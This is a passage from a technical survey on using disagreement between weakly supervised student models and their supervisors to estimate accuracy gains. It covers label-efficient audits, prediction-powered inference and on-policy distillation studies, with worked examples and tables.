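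They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. Its bound was at least as high as the true error in 98.9% of cases, compared with only 12% to 30% for four methods based on the network's confidence, which usually overestimated accuracy. The bound was less precise, however, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the other methods. It also held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make familiar and shifted data look alike, because this training makes it harder for the critic to treat the two differently.

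A limit this loose is better for rejecting a risky model than for ranking several good ones. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) makes the limit more accurate by correcting a conflict in the critic's training. Where familiar and shifted data overlap, the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree on similar items. *ODD* estimates the overlap and discourages the critic from disagreeing there.

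### From other networks to a supervisor

The result on pairs of runs requires both networks to come from the same training procedure, so they have the same expected error. A supervisor and its student come from different procedures, so their error rates can differ by as much as their disagreement rate.

A developer could instead train two students on the same supervisor's labels and compare them with each other. But the calibration proof works for any set of labels, correct or not. If the students are calibrated to the supervisor's labels, the rate at which they disagree with each other equals the rate at which they disagree with the supervisor, not their error rate. The developer can already measure disagreement with the supervisor directly. Two students that had learned to copy the supervisor's errors on long questions, like the students of Burns and colleagues, would agree on those questions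 and both be wrong.

ALine has a similar problem if the supervisor is the only source of labels for the familiar data. "Familiar accuracy" then means agreement with the supervisor, so ALine predicts agreement with the supervisor on the shifted data, which can again be measured directly.

The method fits better if a developer has correct labels for easy tasks and wants to know how models will do on hard ones. It could help the developer compare candidate supervisors trained on correct labels, like those of Burns and colleagues. Adding their students is riskier. Suppose a student and its supervisor are each 90% accurate on easy tasks and agree on 90% of them. On hard tasks both are 70% accurate, but the student copies so many of the supervisor's mistakes that they still agree on 90%. The bracket in the ALine-D equation is then zero, so the equation gives an average accuracy of 90% on hard tasks,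 whatever the slope. Leaving the supervisor out doesn't solve this, because two students that copy the same mistakes also agree too often.

Labels from other tasks may not expose such copying either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests ways to detect when two models agree on a wrong answer. Detectors trained on labels from related datasets had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for a score that used no labels.

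Wrong training labels can reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label. With clean labels, networks that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on shifted ones. This relationship still held, but was weaker, when half the labels were noisy and the networks did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early. Among networks that fit every noisy label, those that were more accurate on familiar images were less accurate on shifted ones. A supervisor's mistakes are usually less random than this noise, so the effect on students could be weaker or stronger. If it were equally strong, the student that did best on labeled easy tasks could be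 among the worst on hard ones.

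## Why disagreement alone cannot decide, and how few labels can

The misfit theorem, the co-training bounds and agreement-on-the-line all need an extra assumption to infer accuracy from disagreement, and checking that assumption requires correct labels. Li and Cai study what disagreement can establish without such an assumption. For linear students, they find that the gain depends on a single average, which can be estimated from a modest number of correct labels but not from unlabeled data.

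### What a student inherits

A linear student that fits its supervisor's labels as closely as it can inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its representation can express and filters out the rest. Its gain, as before, is the filtered error minus A, the error it would have after training on correct labels. Its own error is

student error = A + inherited error

Both parts of the supervisor's error lower its own accuracy, but only the inherited part affects the student's. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisor's error is 5 and A is 2. If the student filters out 4 of the 5, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it filters out only 1, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

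The most accurate supervisor may therefore be the wrong one to train on. Suppose supervisor X has an error of 10.1, of which the student inherits 0.1, and supervisor Y has an error of 1.1, of which the student inherits 1. Y is more accurate, but the student inherits only a tenth as much error from X. Choosing the most accurate mixture of their labels doesn't solve the problem. If their errors are unrelated, that mixture gives X about 10% of the weight, while the mixture that produces the best student gives it 91%. Li and Cai prove that there is no limit to how many times more error the student can inherit from the first mixture than from the second.

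Li and Cai also simulated sets of ten supervisors. When each supervisor's error was spread evenly over all directions, the rank correlation between supervisor accuracy and student accuracy was 0.70. It fell to 0.34 when each supervisor's error tended to lie mostly inside or mostly outside what the student could express. They leave open which case is closer to real supervisors.

### The missing average

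As before, let T be the correct value for an input, W the supervisor's label and S the student's prediction. Subtracting the student's squared error from the supervisor's cancels T² and leaves

gain = average of W² − average of S² − 2 × average of T × (W − S)

For a best-fit linear student, the first two terms together equal the misfit. The reason is that the average of S × (W − S) must be zero, since otherwise the student could fit better by scaling all its predictions up or down. So

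gain = misfit − 2 × average of T × (W − S)

The last average is positive when the student dropped useful information about the truth from the supervisor's predictions, and negative when it dropped something misleading. It is zero if the student can represent the truth, which gives the misfit theorem again. Unlabeled data determine the misfit but not this average, because changing the correct answers would not change any prediction.

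The average cannot be larger than √(A × misfit) in either direction, so

misfit − 2√(A × misfit) ≤ gain ≤ misfit + 2√(A × misfit)

The student must therefore be better than its supervisor if the misfit is more than four times A. A developer who could put an upper limit on A, perhaps from similar tasks with correct labels, could treat a misfit of more than four times that limit as proof of improvement. Without other information, a developer cannot narrow the range of gains, because every gain within it is possible for some set of correct answers.

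Comparing two students requires a different average:

student 1's error − student 2's error = average of S₁² − average of S₂² − 2 × average of T × (S₁ − S₂)

When best-fit students share the same representation, the difference between supervisor and student, W − S, consists entirely of what the students cannot express, while the difference between two students, S₁ − S₂, consists entirely of what they can express. Knowing one average therefore gives no information about the other.

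### Two worlds with the same disagreements

Li and Cai's main example uses inputs made of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1. There are two supervisors:

W₁ = 2u + z + v

W₂ = −2u + z − v

The student's representation contains u and z but not v. Its best fit to each supervisor drops v, which gives S₁ = 2u + z and S₂ = −2u + z. Each student differs from its supervisor by 1 on every input, so both misfits are 1.

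The correct answer is u/2 + v in World A and −u/2 − v in World B. Because the flips are independent, the mean square of any weighted sum of them is the sum of the squared coefficients. In World A, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5u + z − v, so its error is 4.25. The other errors are calculated the same way.

| World | Supervisor | Misfit | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
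|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

In World A, Supervisor 1 is right about v, so its student adds an error of 1 by ignoring v. Supervisor 2 has v backwards, so its student reduces the error from 4 to 1 by ignoring v, a gain of 3. A developer without labels sees the same inputs, supervisors and students in both worlds, and so cannot tell whether a student has gained or lost by ignoring v.

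Knowing the gains would not be enough to choose well either. In both worlds, the supervisor with a gain of 3 produces a student with an error of 8.25, while the supervisor with a gain of −1 produces a better student, with an error of 4.25.

Disagreement alone cannot settle the choice even where the misfit theorem applies. Suppose the correct answer is u/2 in World A and −u/2 in World B. A student can represent either answer, and both gains are 1 in both worlds. In each world, one student has an error of 3.25 and the other 7.25, but the student with the lower error in World A has the higher error in World B.

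In the original example, a developer could train on the average of the two supervisors' labels instead of choosing one supervisor. This gives an error of 2.25 in either world, lower than that of either single-supervisor student. The best mixture gives five-eighths of the weight to supervisor 1 in World A, or to supervisor 2 in World B, and has an error of 2. No label-free method for setting the weights can guarantee an expected error less than 0.25 above the best mixture's in both worlds, so equal weights are as safe as any.

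A single correct label would distinguish the two worlds. For example, when u and v are both 1, the answer is 1.5 in World A and −1.5 in World B.

The example proves that no label-free rule works in every world, but it doesn't show how often such rules fail. Most of the students that Burns and colleagues trained beat their supervisors, and a developer might reasonably expect the same on a similar task. That expectation would still rest on correct labels from other tasks.

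### When the supervisors' training is known

Supervisors usually learned from some correct answers, and knowing exactly how they learned can narrow down what the truth might be. Suppose a developer knows which features each supervisor uses, and that each supervisor is the best linear fit to the truth from its features. The supervisors' labels then determine the part of the truth that those features can express, but not the rest.

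Li and Cai call a student's overlap with this hidden part its *leakage*. If no student leaks, the developer can calculate every gain without labels. If all students leak in exactly the same way, the developer can rank the students but cannot calculate their gains. If their leakages differ, even the ranking may depend on the hidden part.

Leakage occurs when a student's features combine information that the supervisors used with information that none of them had. In another of Li and Cai's examples, supervisor 1 has access only to u, supervisor 2 has access only to v, and the truth is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. The best fits are W₁ = u and W₂ = v, and the student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. Both supervisors have an error of 5 and a misfit of 5/6, whichever truth holds. Under the first truth, supervisor 1's student has an error of 4.83 and supervisor 2's has 7.5. The second truth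 reverses these errors. The selection rule of Charikar and colleagues, supervisor error minus misfit, gives 4.17 for both supervisors. Knowing how accurate the supervisors are and how they were trained is not enough to choose between them.

With at least three supervisors, an assumption like the independence used in co-training can help. Li and Cai require the noise in each supervisor's labels to be unrelated to the predictions of the *other* supervisors' students. Under other mild conditions, unlabeled data then determine every comparison between students up to one unknown number. It isn't enough for the supervisors' errors to be unrelated before training, because the student's filtering can make them related.

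Unlabeled data cannot confirm these assumptions, and nobody has an exact training equation for a human expert or a language model. Other label-free measures, including a metric by Xue and colleagues that compares representations, also depend on assumptions about the models.

### What correct labels cost

Li and Cai call an item with a correct label an *anchor*. If Y is the label on an anchor, averaging

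(W − Y)² − (S − Y)²

over randomly chosen anchors estimates the gain. Random noise in Y does not bias the estimate, because Y² cancels. An anchor on which student and supervisor agree contributes exactly zero.

The number of anchors needed depends mostly on how large the gain is. In the simplest version of their setting, where the misfit is 1 and the labels have noise variance σ², about

8σ² × ln(1/δ) / (gain)²

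anchors are enough to get the sign of the gain right with probability 1 − δ. For σ² = 1, a gain of 0.5 and 95% confidence, that is 96 anchors. A gain half as large takes four times as many.

The number of anchors needed grows much more slowly than the number of supervisors being checked. In a simulation with gains of 0.25 in either direction, Li and Cai counted the anchors needed to get every sign right in 90% of runs. When the supervisors' disagreements with their students were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256. When every supervisor differed from its student in the same way, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough, regardless of the number of supervisors.

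The choice of a mixture of m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown averages, however many features the student has. If v² is an upper limit on the expected squared label at any input, then with n anchors the expected excess error over the best mixture is at most v²(m − 1)/n. For five supervisors, v² = 1 and 100 anchors, the expected excess error is at most 0.04.

Those anchors could also serve as training data. In a simulation where the student had 50 features and the truth depended mainly on a few features, training on anchors alone overtook weak supervision after a few dozen anchors. The supervisors are most useful when anchors are scarce and the task is complicated.

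Random anchors can also miss rare kinds of input. If a certain kind of question makes up 1% of a task, 100 random anchors have a 37% chance of containing none, and a supervisor that does very badly on those questions could then look fine.

The formulas and label counts apply to squared error and linear students with fixed settings. They do not cover fine-tuning a whole network, except where a linear approximation is accurate. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic. The basic obstacle applies to any kind of model, because the correct answers could be different while every prediction stayed the same.

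### Auditing the disputed items

On a task with two possible answers, the gain is D(2q − 1). The developer can measure the disagreement rate D on as many unlabeled items as they like. Only the correction share q needs labels, and only for items on which the student and supervisor disagree. The developer can estimate q by having an expert label a random sample of these items and counting how often the student is right.

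Suppose D is 20% and the student is right on 70 of 100 labeled disputes. The estimated gain is 0.2 × (1.4 − 1) = 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × 2D × √(q(1 − q)/n) = 3.6 points

The gain is therefore probably between 4.4 and 11.6 points. If the developer had labeled 100 items drawn from the whole task, only about 20 would have been disputed, and the margin would have been 8.6 points, too wide to rule out a loss. If the developer measures D on 10,000 items, uncertainty in D adds less than 0.02 points to the margin.

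The saving is larger when disagreement is rare. The table assumes that the student wins 70% of disputes.

| Disagreement rate | Gain | Margin, 100 disputed items | Margin, 100 random items | Random items needed to match 100 disputed ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | ±0.9 | ±4.4 | about 2,360 |
| 20% | 8 points | ±3.6 | ±8.6 | about 580 |
| 40% | 16 points | ±7.2 | ±12.0 | about 280 |

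Even fewer labels may be enough to tell whether the student is better at all, since that depends only on whether q is above one half. If the two models were equally likely to win each dispute, one of them would win at least 15 of 20 disputes only about 4% of the time. A narrow advantage takes more labels to establish. If the student wins 55% of disputes, the 95% interval around that figure excludes one half only after about 380 labels.

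The audit measures the gain but not the student's accuracy, because it does not detect mistakes that the student and supervisor share. With more than two possible answers, both may be wrong even when they disagree. The gain is then D times the difference between the share of disagreements the student gets right and the share the supervisor gets right.

The expert's mistakes also affect the measured gain. If the expert picks the wrong side in 20% of disputes, regardless of which side is right, the gain shrinks from 8 points to 4.8 but stays positive. Mistakes that favor one side are worse. An expert with the same blind spots as the supervisor might reject 25 of the student's 70 correct answers, which would turn the 8-point gain into an apparent 2-point loss. Hiding which model gave which answer prevents deliberate favoritism but doesn't remove shared blind spots.

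### Choosing between students

To choose between two students, a developer should label the items that the students answer differently, even if they had different supervisors. All other items affect both students' accuracies equally.

Suppose two students are 82% and 80% accurate and disagree on 20% of items. The better one is right on 55% of those items, so telling them apart takes about 380 labels. A developer who stops earlier may choose the wrong student, but would lose only 2 points of accuracy.

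With more than two students, the developer can label the items on which at least two of them differ. *Activized Learning* (2011) traces a similar method of training classifiers to a 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate classifiers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one, so their unanimous answers must be right, and it requests labels only where they disagree. An audit does not need this guarantee, because unanimous answers do not affect the ranking even when they are wrong.

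Picking the student with the largest measured gain overstates that gain, because the student wins partly by luck. Li and Cai simulated 32 students with no true gain and selected the one that appeared best. The usual confidence interval for the winner missed the true value too often. Wider intervals that cover all 32 students at once solved the problem, as did checking the winner on fresh labels.

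Labeling only disputes works for accuracy, but not for every score. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) examines F1, which combines how many of a classifier's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers / ("yes" answers given + true cases)

Suppose classifiers A and B both answer "yes" on the same 40 items. A also answers "yes" on ten more, of which four are true cases, and neither classifier misses any other true cases. If all 40 shared answers are right, B has the higher F1, 0.95 against 0.94. If only ten of the 40 are right, A has the higher F1, 0.44 against 0.37. The labels on the ten disputed items are the same in both situations, so they can't determine which classifier has the higher F1.

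Ranking two classifiers can therefore require some labels on items where they agree. The study tested this on 3,200 pairs of classifiers with 500 items each. Certifying a winner took 121 labels on average, or 75 if the chosen classifier's F1 was allowed to be up to 0.01 below the other's.

### Adding predictions to the audit

An audit uses unlabeled items to measure D and labels to measure q. A more general way to combine the two kinds of data comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. A model predicts the quantity of interest for every item, and a small random sample of correct labels shows how far off the predictions are on average:

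estimate = average prediction on unlabeled items − average of (prediction − correct value) on labeled items

Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Even if the predictions are biased, the second term removes the bias. Li and Cai's anchor method uses the same kind of correction.

Estimating a gain this way means scoring each item 1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right and 0 if they agree. The average score is the gain. Treating all disagreement as improvement amounts to predicting a score of 1 on every disputed item, so the average prediction is D. In the example with a gain of 8 points, correcting this prediction with 100 random labels gives a margin of 9.3 points. The prediction makes the estimate less precise, because the labels alone give a margin of 8.6.

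*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the method ignores the predictions, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to human evaluation, points out that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example the best λ is 0.4, which reduces the margin to 8.0 points. Labeling only disputed items reduces it to 3.6 points, so here the choice of items to label matters far more than the choice of λ.

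The two ideas can also be combined. Suppose a language-model judge guesses who is right in every dispute and is correct 85% of the time, whichever side is right. With a large pool of disputes and the best λ, adding its guesses to the 100 expert labels would reduce the margin from 3.6 points to 2.7. About 55 expert labels with the judge would give the same margin as 100 without it. A judge whose guesses were unrelated to the truth would save no labels. Using a judge this way is safer than letting it settle disputes alone, because the expert labels correct any bias it has toward models similar to itself.

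A developer who roughly knows the judge's accuracy can estimate how many labels it will save before paying for them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many correct labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They reduce to the usual sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative. Planning as if the predictions were correct labels would make the sample too small.

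## When high disagreement means damage and low disagreement hides shared errors

Most of the evidence that disagreement accompanies improvement comes from students that were stronger than their supervisors. Charikar and colleagues found that disagreement can measure damage when the supervisor has the better representation, which can happen even if the student is larger. A developer without labels therefore can't assume that disagreement means improvement just because the student is the larger model.

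### When the supervisor has the better representation

Charikar and colleagues reran their synthetic experiments with the roles reversed, making the eight-layer network the supervisor and the two-layer network the student. They also reversed the roles in experiments where they had made both representations by adding random noise to the weights of the true one. The supervisor's representation originally had five times as much noise as the student's, and the reversal swapped these noise levels. In both reversed experiments, the student's accuracy fell by about the amount of its misfit, whereas it had originally risen by about that much.

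A supervisor with a good representation gives nearly correct labels. If W is close to T, the student's distance from W is almost the same as its distance from T, so the misfit is approximately the student's error. The supervisor's own error is close to zero, which leaves

gain ≈ −misfit

In the other experiment, Charikar and colleagues again used the larger network as the student, but cut the pretraining data for both networks to a sixteenth, from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. Gain again fell as misfit rose. They attribute this to the simpler network learning the better representation from so little data, which made the larger student the weaker model in practice. They conclude that the model with the better representation should count as the strong one. Comparing representations, unlike comparing model sizes, requires correct labels for at least some tasks.

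If the supervisor is known to be accurate, a high disagreement rate can even prove that the student is worse. Because D is at most the sum of the two error rates,

student error ≥ D − supervisor error

The student must therefore be worse than the supervisor if D is more than twice the supervisor's error rate. If an expert is wrong on at most 5% of items and the student disagrees with the expert on 12%, the student is wrong on at least 7%. For squared error, the student must be worse if the misfit is more than four times the supervisor's error. Under Li and Cai's rule for best-fit linear students, however, the student must be better if the misfit is more than four times the error it would have after training on correct labels. A developer can therefore use a large misfit to prove either damage or improvement, depending on which of the two models they already have reason to trust.

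### Stronger students that lose accuracy

Even a much stronger student can be wrong in most of its disagreements. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B on labels from two smaller models, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, they compared ordinary training with several other losses, including the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

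| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, confidence loss | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the student trained with the confidence loss scored 2.7 points below GPT-2, its supervisor. Students trained with two other losses also scored below GPT-2, at 61.0% and 62.8%. In all three cases, the student must have been right on fewer than half of the questions where it disagreed with GPT-2. For example, if the student trained with the confidence loss disagreed on 20% of the questions, it was right on 43% of those.

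The same student reached 89.9% with correct labels, so lack of ability doesn't explain the result. On the same task with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the confidence loss did better than ordinary training. A possible explanation is that the loss trains the student partly on its own current answers, and GPT-2's poor labels made too many of those answers wrong. Burns and colleagues found that this loss raised disagreement in their experiments. If it did so here too, a developer who took higher disagreement as a good sign would have chosen the confidence loss over ordinary training in all four rows, and would have been wrong in the third.

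A student can also go wrong by overfitting when labeled examples are scarce. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes this in a simplified image task where each input contains some useful signal and some noise. Depending on the number of examples, the overfitting is either harmless or prevents the student from generalizing. Misleading clues in the data are another cause. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines this problem and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That could make matters worse if the student is confident because it relies on the misleading clue.

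### Agreement with a stronger supervisor

Developers often train a small model on the judgments of a larger one. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a response, and the supervisor calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) given the student's text so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the supervisor's. Because the supervisor is the stronger model, one would expect disagreement to indicate the student's mistakes and agreement to indicate sound reasoning.

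Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, tested this on 1,024 responses to mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the supervisor. For each token, Ma calculated

r = ln(student's probability) − ln(supervisor's probability)

divergence = e^(−r) − 1 + r

The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Ma counted a token as high-divergence when its divergence exceeded 0.15, meaning the student's probability was more than about 1.8 times the supervisor's or less than about 0.6 times it. The table groups all tokens by divergence and by whether the response reached the correct final answer.

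| | In correct responses | In wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low divergence | 24.6% | 67.8% |
| High divergence | 1.6% | 6.0% |

Correct responses contained 21.3% of the high-divergence tokens and 26.6% of the low-divergence ones. Disagreement was therefore slightly more common in wrong responses, but the 95% intervals overlap. Neither figure measures the share of disagreements that are corrections, because a token in a wrong response may be sound, and the supervisor's preferred token might not have made the response correct.

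By far the largest group was low-divergence tokens in wrong responses, which Ma calls *agreement-on-failure*. About 74% of all tokens were in wrong responses, partly because wrong responses were longer, and 92% of all tokens had low divergence. If divergence were unrelated to correctness, about 68% of tokens would fall into this group, which is almost exactly the share Ma found. More importantly, agreement did little to lower the chance of failure.

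The student and supervisor can agree even when the response is wrong, because the supervisor evaluates each token as a continuation of the student's own text. After the student makes a mistake, the next steps may follow sensibly from it, and the supervisor then gives them a high probability. In one response that ended in 16 instead of the correct answer, 14, 93.7% of the tokens had low divergence.

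The supervisor's failure to solve some of the problems doesn't fully explain this. Ma repeated the test on problems that the supervisor had solved in all four attempts. The student's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 86.9%, but 14.8% of tokens were still low-divergence tokens in wrong responses, again about the share expected if divergence and correctness were unrelated. On the full set of problems, an older pair of models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, gave 67.7%, nearly the same result as the first pair.

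Averaging disagreement over a whole response doesn't reliably identify wrong responses either. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) tested this in *DiffGate*, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the supervisor. The AUROC for separating right from wrong responses was 0.50 and 0.49 on two sets of mathematics problems, no better than chance, and 0.60 on programming problems. Total disagreement predicted errors better, but mainly because longer responses accumulate more of it and are also more often wrong. They therefore choose which responses to correct by automatically checking the final answer, and use the supervisor only to decide how to change them.

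Many of these disagreements concern wording. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), the training signal from teacher-student disagreement was 3.5 times as strong at style-related tokens as at mathematical ones. A developer who measures disagreement token by token may mostly be measuring differences in writing style. Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem.

### Which disagreements are worth correcting

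One way to test whether the student or the supervisor is right when they disagree is to replace the student's token with the supervisor's as the student writes its solution, then check the final answer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the supervisor. On a sample of 200 mathematics problems, the student alone was right 28.4% of the time and the supervisor 76.9%. Replacing the student's token at about 90% of the disagreements raised its accuracy to 74.5%.

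In this experiment, with about 25 replacements per response, choosing the places where the models disagreed most was 15 to 18 points better than choosing disputed places at random. But the strength of the disagreement and the other features Li and colleagues tested were poor at predicting whether any single replacement would help, with a combined AUROC of 0.554. Strong disagreement is a reasonable guide to where a much better supervisor should step in, even though average disagreement doesn't show which responses are wrong.

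The corrections may also do harm on problems that the student could solve but the supervisor could not. On these problems, overruling the student reduced the number of correct responses from five in 16 to three in 16. This difference could easily be chance, but it illustrates why the supervisor's higher overall accuracy is a poor reason to trust it on every kind of problem.

A student may also be unable to learn from a disagreement in which the supervisor is right. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, consider whether the supervisor's preferred tokens are ones that the student already finds plausible. Let C be the share of the supervisor's probability that falls on the student's 16 most likely tokens. With disagreement and C both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they define

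learnable disagreement = disagreement × C

incompatible disagreement = disagreement × (1 − C)

They then trained the student and measured how much closer it moved to the supervisor's probabilities on the same text. Learnable disagreement predicted this movement about twice as strongly as incompatible disagreement, with regression coefficients of about 0.087 and 0.044. They also trained the student on subsets of the tokens where it was confident but the supervisor strongly disagreed. Tokens with high learnable disagreement moved the student closer to the supervisor, those with low learnable disagreement moved it further away, and those with high incompatible disagreement had little effect.

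A student can move closer to its supervisor without becoming more accurate, so Wang and colleagues also tested the students on six benchmarks. Training on every token raised the student's average score in three pairs of models. In the fourth, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B supervised Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the average from 30.0 to 28.8 and the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 56.3 to 52.5. Training on only the tenth of tokens with the most learnable disagreement raised the average to 30.6, but the MATH-500 score still fell, to 55.3. Even when a student can learn from a disagreement, it may therefore have been better off keeping its own answer.

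The amount of disagreement was also an incomplete guide to supervisor quality in a video task. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to track changes in a video, using the model's own predictions from other sets of frames as the supervisor. Two such supervisors had nearly the same average disagreement with the student, 0.0051 and 0.0054, but led to accuracies of 35.1% and 37.4%. Training on the true state of the scene gave the lowest disagreement and the lowest accuracy, 33.9%. The paper suggests that a supervisor must provide new information that the student can still infer from its own frames.

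### Errors that agreement hides

A student can match its supervisor almost perfectly while both miss part of the task. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this with three small networks: a supervisor, a student, and one that generates the correct answers. The correct answers depend on a factor that the supervisor cannot represent. The student learns only from the supervisor's outputs, so the strength of this factor does not affect the student's training. They prove that as the factor becomes stronger, the student's error against the supervisor stays exactly the same while its error against the correct answers rises.

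A simpler linear example works the same way. Let u and z be independent random variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is u + cz, the supervisor outputs u, and the student outputs 0.9u.

| Strength of missing factor (c) | Misfit | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

For any supervisor and student,

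student error − misfit = supervisor error + 2 × average of (T − W)(W − S)

If the student copies its supervisor perfectly, W − S is zero everywhere and the student has the same error as the supervisor. In Hara and Hino's numerical experiments, which halve all squared errors, the difference on the left side of the equation was zero without the missing factor. It reached about 0.27 when the factor was strongest and the network generating the answers had the most units. Making the student larger barely changed this difference, so a developer who saw a small misfit and a high true error would do better to replace the supervisor than to enlarge the student.

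In the linear example, the missing factor adds the same amount to both models' errors, so the gain stays at −0.01 and the ranking of students trained by one supervisor doesn't change. A comparison between supervisors could still go badly wrong, because the supervisor that misses the most might have the student that copies it best. The analysis also assumes that the student can't learn about the missing factor from another source. A pretrained student may have already learned about it in pretraining, which is one way weak-to-strong generalization can occur.

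*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found that students inherited some of their supervisor's errors when classifying jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Distillation reduced the divergence between student and supervisor in all 30 pairs of models, by more than half on average, and it removed many more mistakes than it added. But for some groups of jets, students trained without the supervisor did better than the supervisor, and distillation pulled students toward its mistakes.

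With enough training data, copying can erase a student's advantage over its supervisor. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes language models that learned from smaller supervisors on 8 to 512 billion tokens. The students did better than their supervisors only when data was limited. With more data, their loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. A developer watching the student approach its supervisor could have mistaken this for progress.

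### Evidence about the correction share before deployment

Knowing which model is stronger helps in estimating q, but it isn't enough. The BoolQ student was 25 points more accurate than GPT-2 when each had trained on correct labels, yet it was still wrong in most of its disagreements under three of the loss functions. Evidence about the disputed items themselves would be better.

One way to estimate q is to use a classifier that predicts whether the student knows the answer to a question. Lang, Huang and Li train one by recording which questions with known answers Qwen-14B gets right. On a two-answer task, the classifier's average predicted probability that the student is right on the disputed items is an estimate of q. How useful the classifier is depends on how similar the new task is to the one it was trained on. The table compares classifiers trained on labels for the task itself with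 one trained only on ARC, a set of science questions.

| Task | AUROC, labels from the same task | AUROC, labels from ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ARC classifier worked well on other science questions but was slightly worse than chance on mathematics. Even a high AUROC may not be enough to estimate q, because AUROC measures whether the classifier ranks known questions above unknown ones, while estimating q requires the probabilities to be right on average. The classifier was also tested on all questions and may do worse on the disputed ones. Still, its judgments had some value on BoolQ. The selective training method that Lang, Huang and Li built on the classifier raised the student trained with GPT-2's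 labels to 68.6%, above its supervisor.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to judge whether a supervisor's label is correct. On a two-answer task, this also settles whether the student is right in a dispute, because the student is right whenever the supervisor is wrong. The paper also cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilize training completely when the data shift. A developer should therefore check such a method on labeled items from the new task before relying on it.

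Some tasks allow direct checks, such as running a program or verifying a final answer. These checks settle disagreements without an expert, but only for the part of the task they cover. To find where a response went wrong, Ma suggests labeling individual steps, letting the supervisor continue from different points in the student's text, or comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same problem.

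Where none of these is available, a developer can fall back on an expert audit of disputed items, adding some items on which the models agree to catch shared errors. On a two-answer task,

student error = D(1 − q) + (1 − D) × error rate on agreed items

Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of items (D) and the student is right on 70% of those (q = 0.7). The student's mistakes on disputed items then make up 6% of the task. Its total error is 6% if the models are always right when they agree, but 18% if they are wrong on 15% of agreed items. The student's gain over the supervisor is 8 points in both cases. If an expert labels 100 agreed items and finds 15 wrong, the error from agreed items is an estimated 12 points, with a 95% margin of about 5.6 points.

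## Ranking checkpoints and training recipes

All checkpoints of one training run learn from the same supervisor, so differences in supervisor accuracy can't affect their ranking. Disagreement can still be a poor way to rank them, because its cause changes during training. At first, the student disagrees with its supervisor because it hasn't learned the task. Once it has, it disagrees mainly where the supervisor is wrong. If training continues, the student may learn to copy those errors too, and much of the useful disagreement disappears.

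The table follows an imaginary run on a two-answer task, with a supervisor that is right on 70% of items.

| Checkpoint | Disagreement (D) | Correction share (q) | Only student right | Only supervisor right | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 0.45 | 18% | 22% | 66% |
| Middle | 20% | 0.75 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
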